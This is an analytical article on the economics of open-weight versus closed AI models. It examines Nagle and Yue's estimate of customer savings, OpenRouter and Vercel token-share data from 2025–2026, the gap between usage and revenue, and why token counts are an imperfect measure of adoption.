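Even if customers saved money by no longer paying $2.00 for GPT-4.1, OpenAI would lose most of what they saved. The economy as a whole would gain only if open models used less computing power for the same work, or if lower prices led people to use AI for tasks that had been too expensive. Prices would probably change too, because closed developers could cut theirs to keep customers, and hosts of open models might not have enough chips to serve everyone at the old price.

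Nagle is Advising Chief Economist at the Linux Foundation, which sponsored the $8.8 trillion paper. In *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025), he presented a Linux Foundation report that Meta had commissioned, and repeated the claim that companies would spend 3.5 times more without open source, without mentioning that they could buy replacements. He is much more careful in his paper with Yue, which describes the extrapolation as a rough estimate and acknowledges that customers may have good reasons for their choices.

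### Usage and revenue in 2026

Customers on OpenRouter have since moved heavily towards open models. Taboga tracked the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens on OpenRouter | Tokens used by the four laboratories' closed models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
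| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The remaining 77% in July included closed models from other companies. The four laboratories' token volume almost tripled in the first half of 2026, while everyone else's rose nearly sixteenfold. Much of the growth in open models may therefore have come from new work rather than from customers who switched, so it does not show that users have made the savings Nagle and Yue calculated.

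Open models also lead on Vercel's AI Gateway, another service that passes requests to many providers. They processed 56% of its tokens in August 2026, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights that month.

In July 2026 Mozilla reported that open models had roughly a third of usage and 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites the same report but gives the shares as 20% of usage and 4% of revenue. Those shares match Nagle and Yue's results for the summer of 2025 and are probably out of date.

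For open models to have a third of usage but 4% of revenue, they would have to cost about a twelfth as much as closed ones. At the 2025 price ratio of about a sixth, a third of usage would bring in 7% of revenue, and the 56% share on Vercel would bring in 17%. Open models have also become more expensive in some cases, such as Kimi K3, so their current share of revenue may well be higher than 4%.

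Tokens are an imperfect measure of how much work a model does. A verbose model such as K3 gains market share by this measure without doing more for its users, and cheap models attract bulk work that nobody would send to an expensive one. In the week to 22 November 2026, a single DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

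OpenRouter's figures also leave out most of the market, including customers who buy directly from a developer or through a cloud company, people who use apps such as ChatGPT, and organisations that run models on their own machines. OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models, so they are probably more willing than most to try open ones. Nagle and Yue argue that customers elsewhere are therefore missing even larger savings. That follows only if those customers would find open models equally suitable, but a bank that buys directly from OpenAI may have stricter requirements than a programmer who uses OpenRouter.

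The mix of users is changing too. In November 2026 Hugging Face began sending its users' language model requests through OpenRouter, according to *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026). Hugging Face's users come mainly for open models, so the share of open models on OpenRouter could rise even if nobody switches models.

The missing usage includes a large volume from fine-tuned models, which Nagle and Yue's study excluded. The hosting company Fireworks said in November 2026 that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' own fine-tuned models, according to Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*. That is at least 280 trillion a week, a third more than OpenRouter's entire traffic. Closed models also have large unrecorded markets, in subscriptions and direct sales. Lambert considers all the available measures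 of open-model adoption very imprecise, and none of them yet shows what share of the world's AI use runs on open weights.
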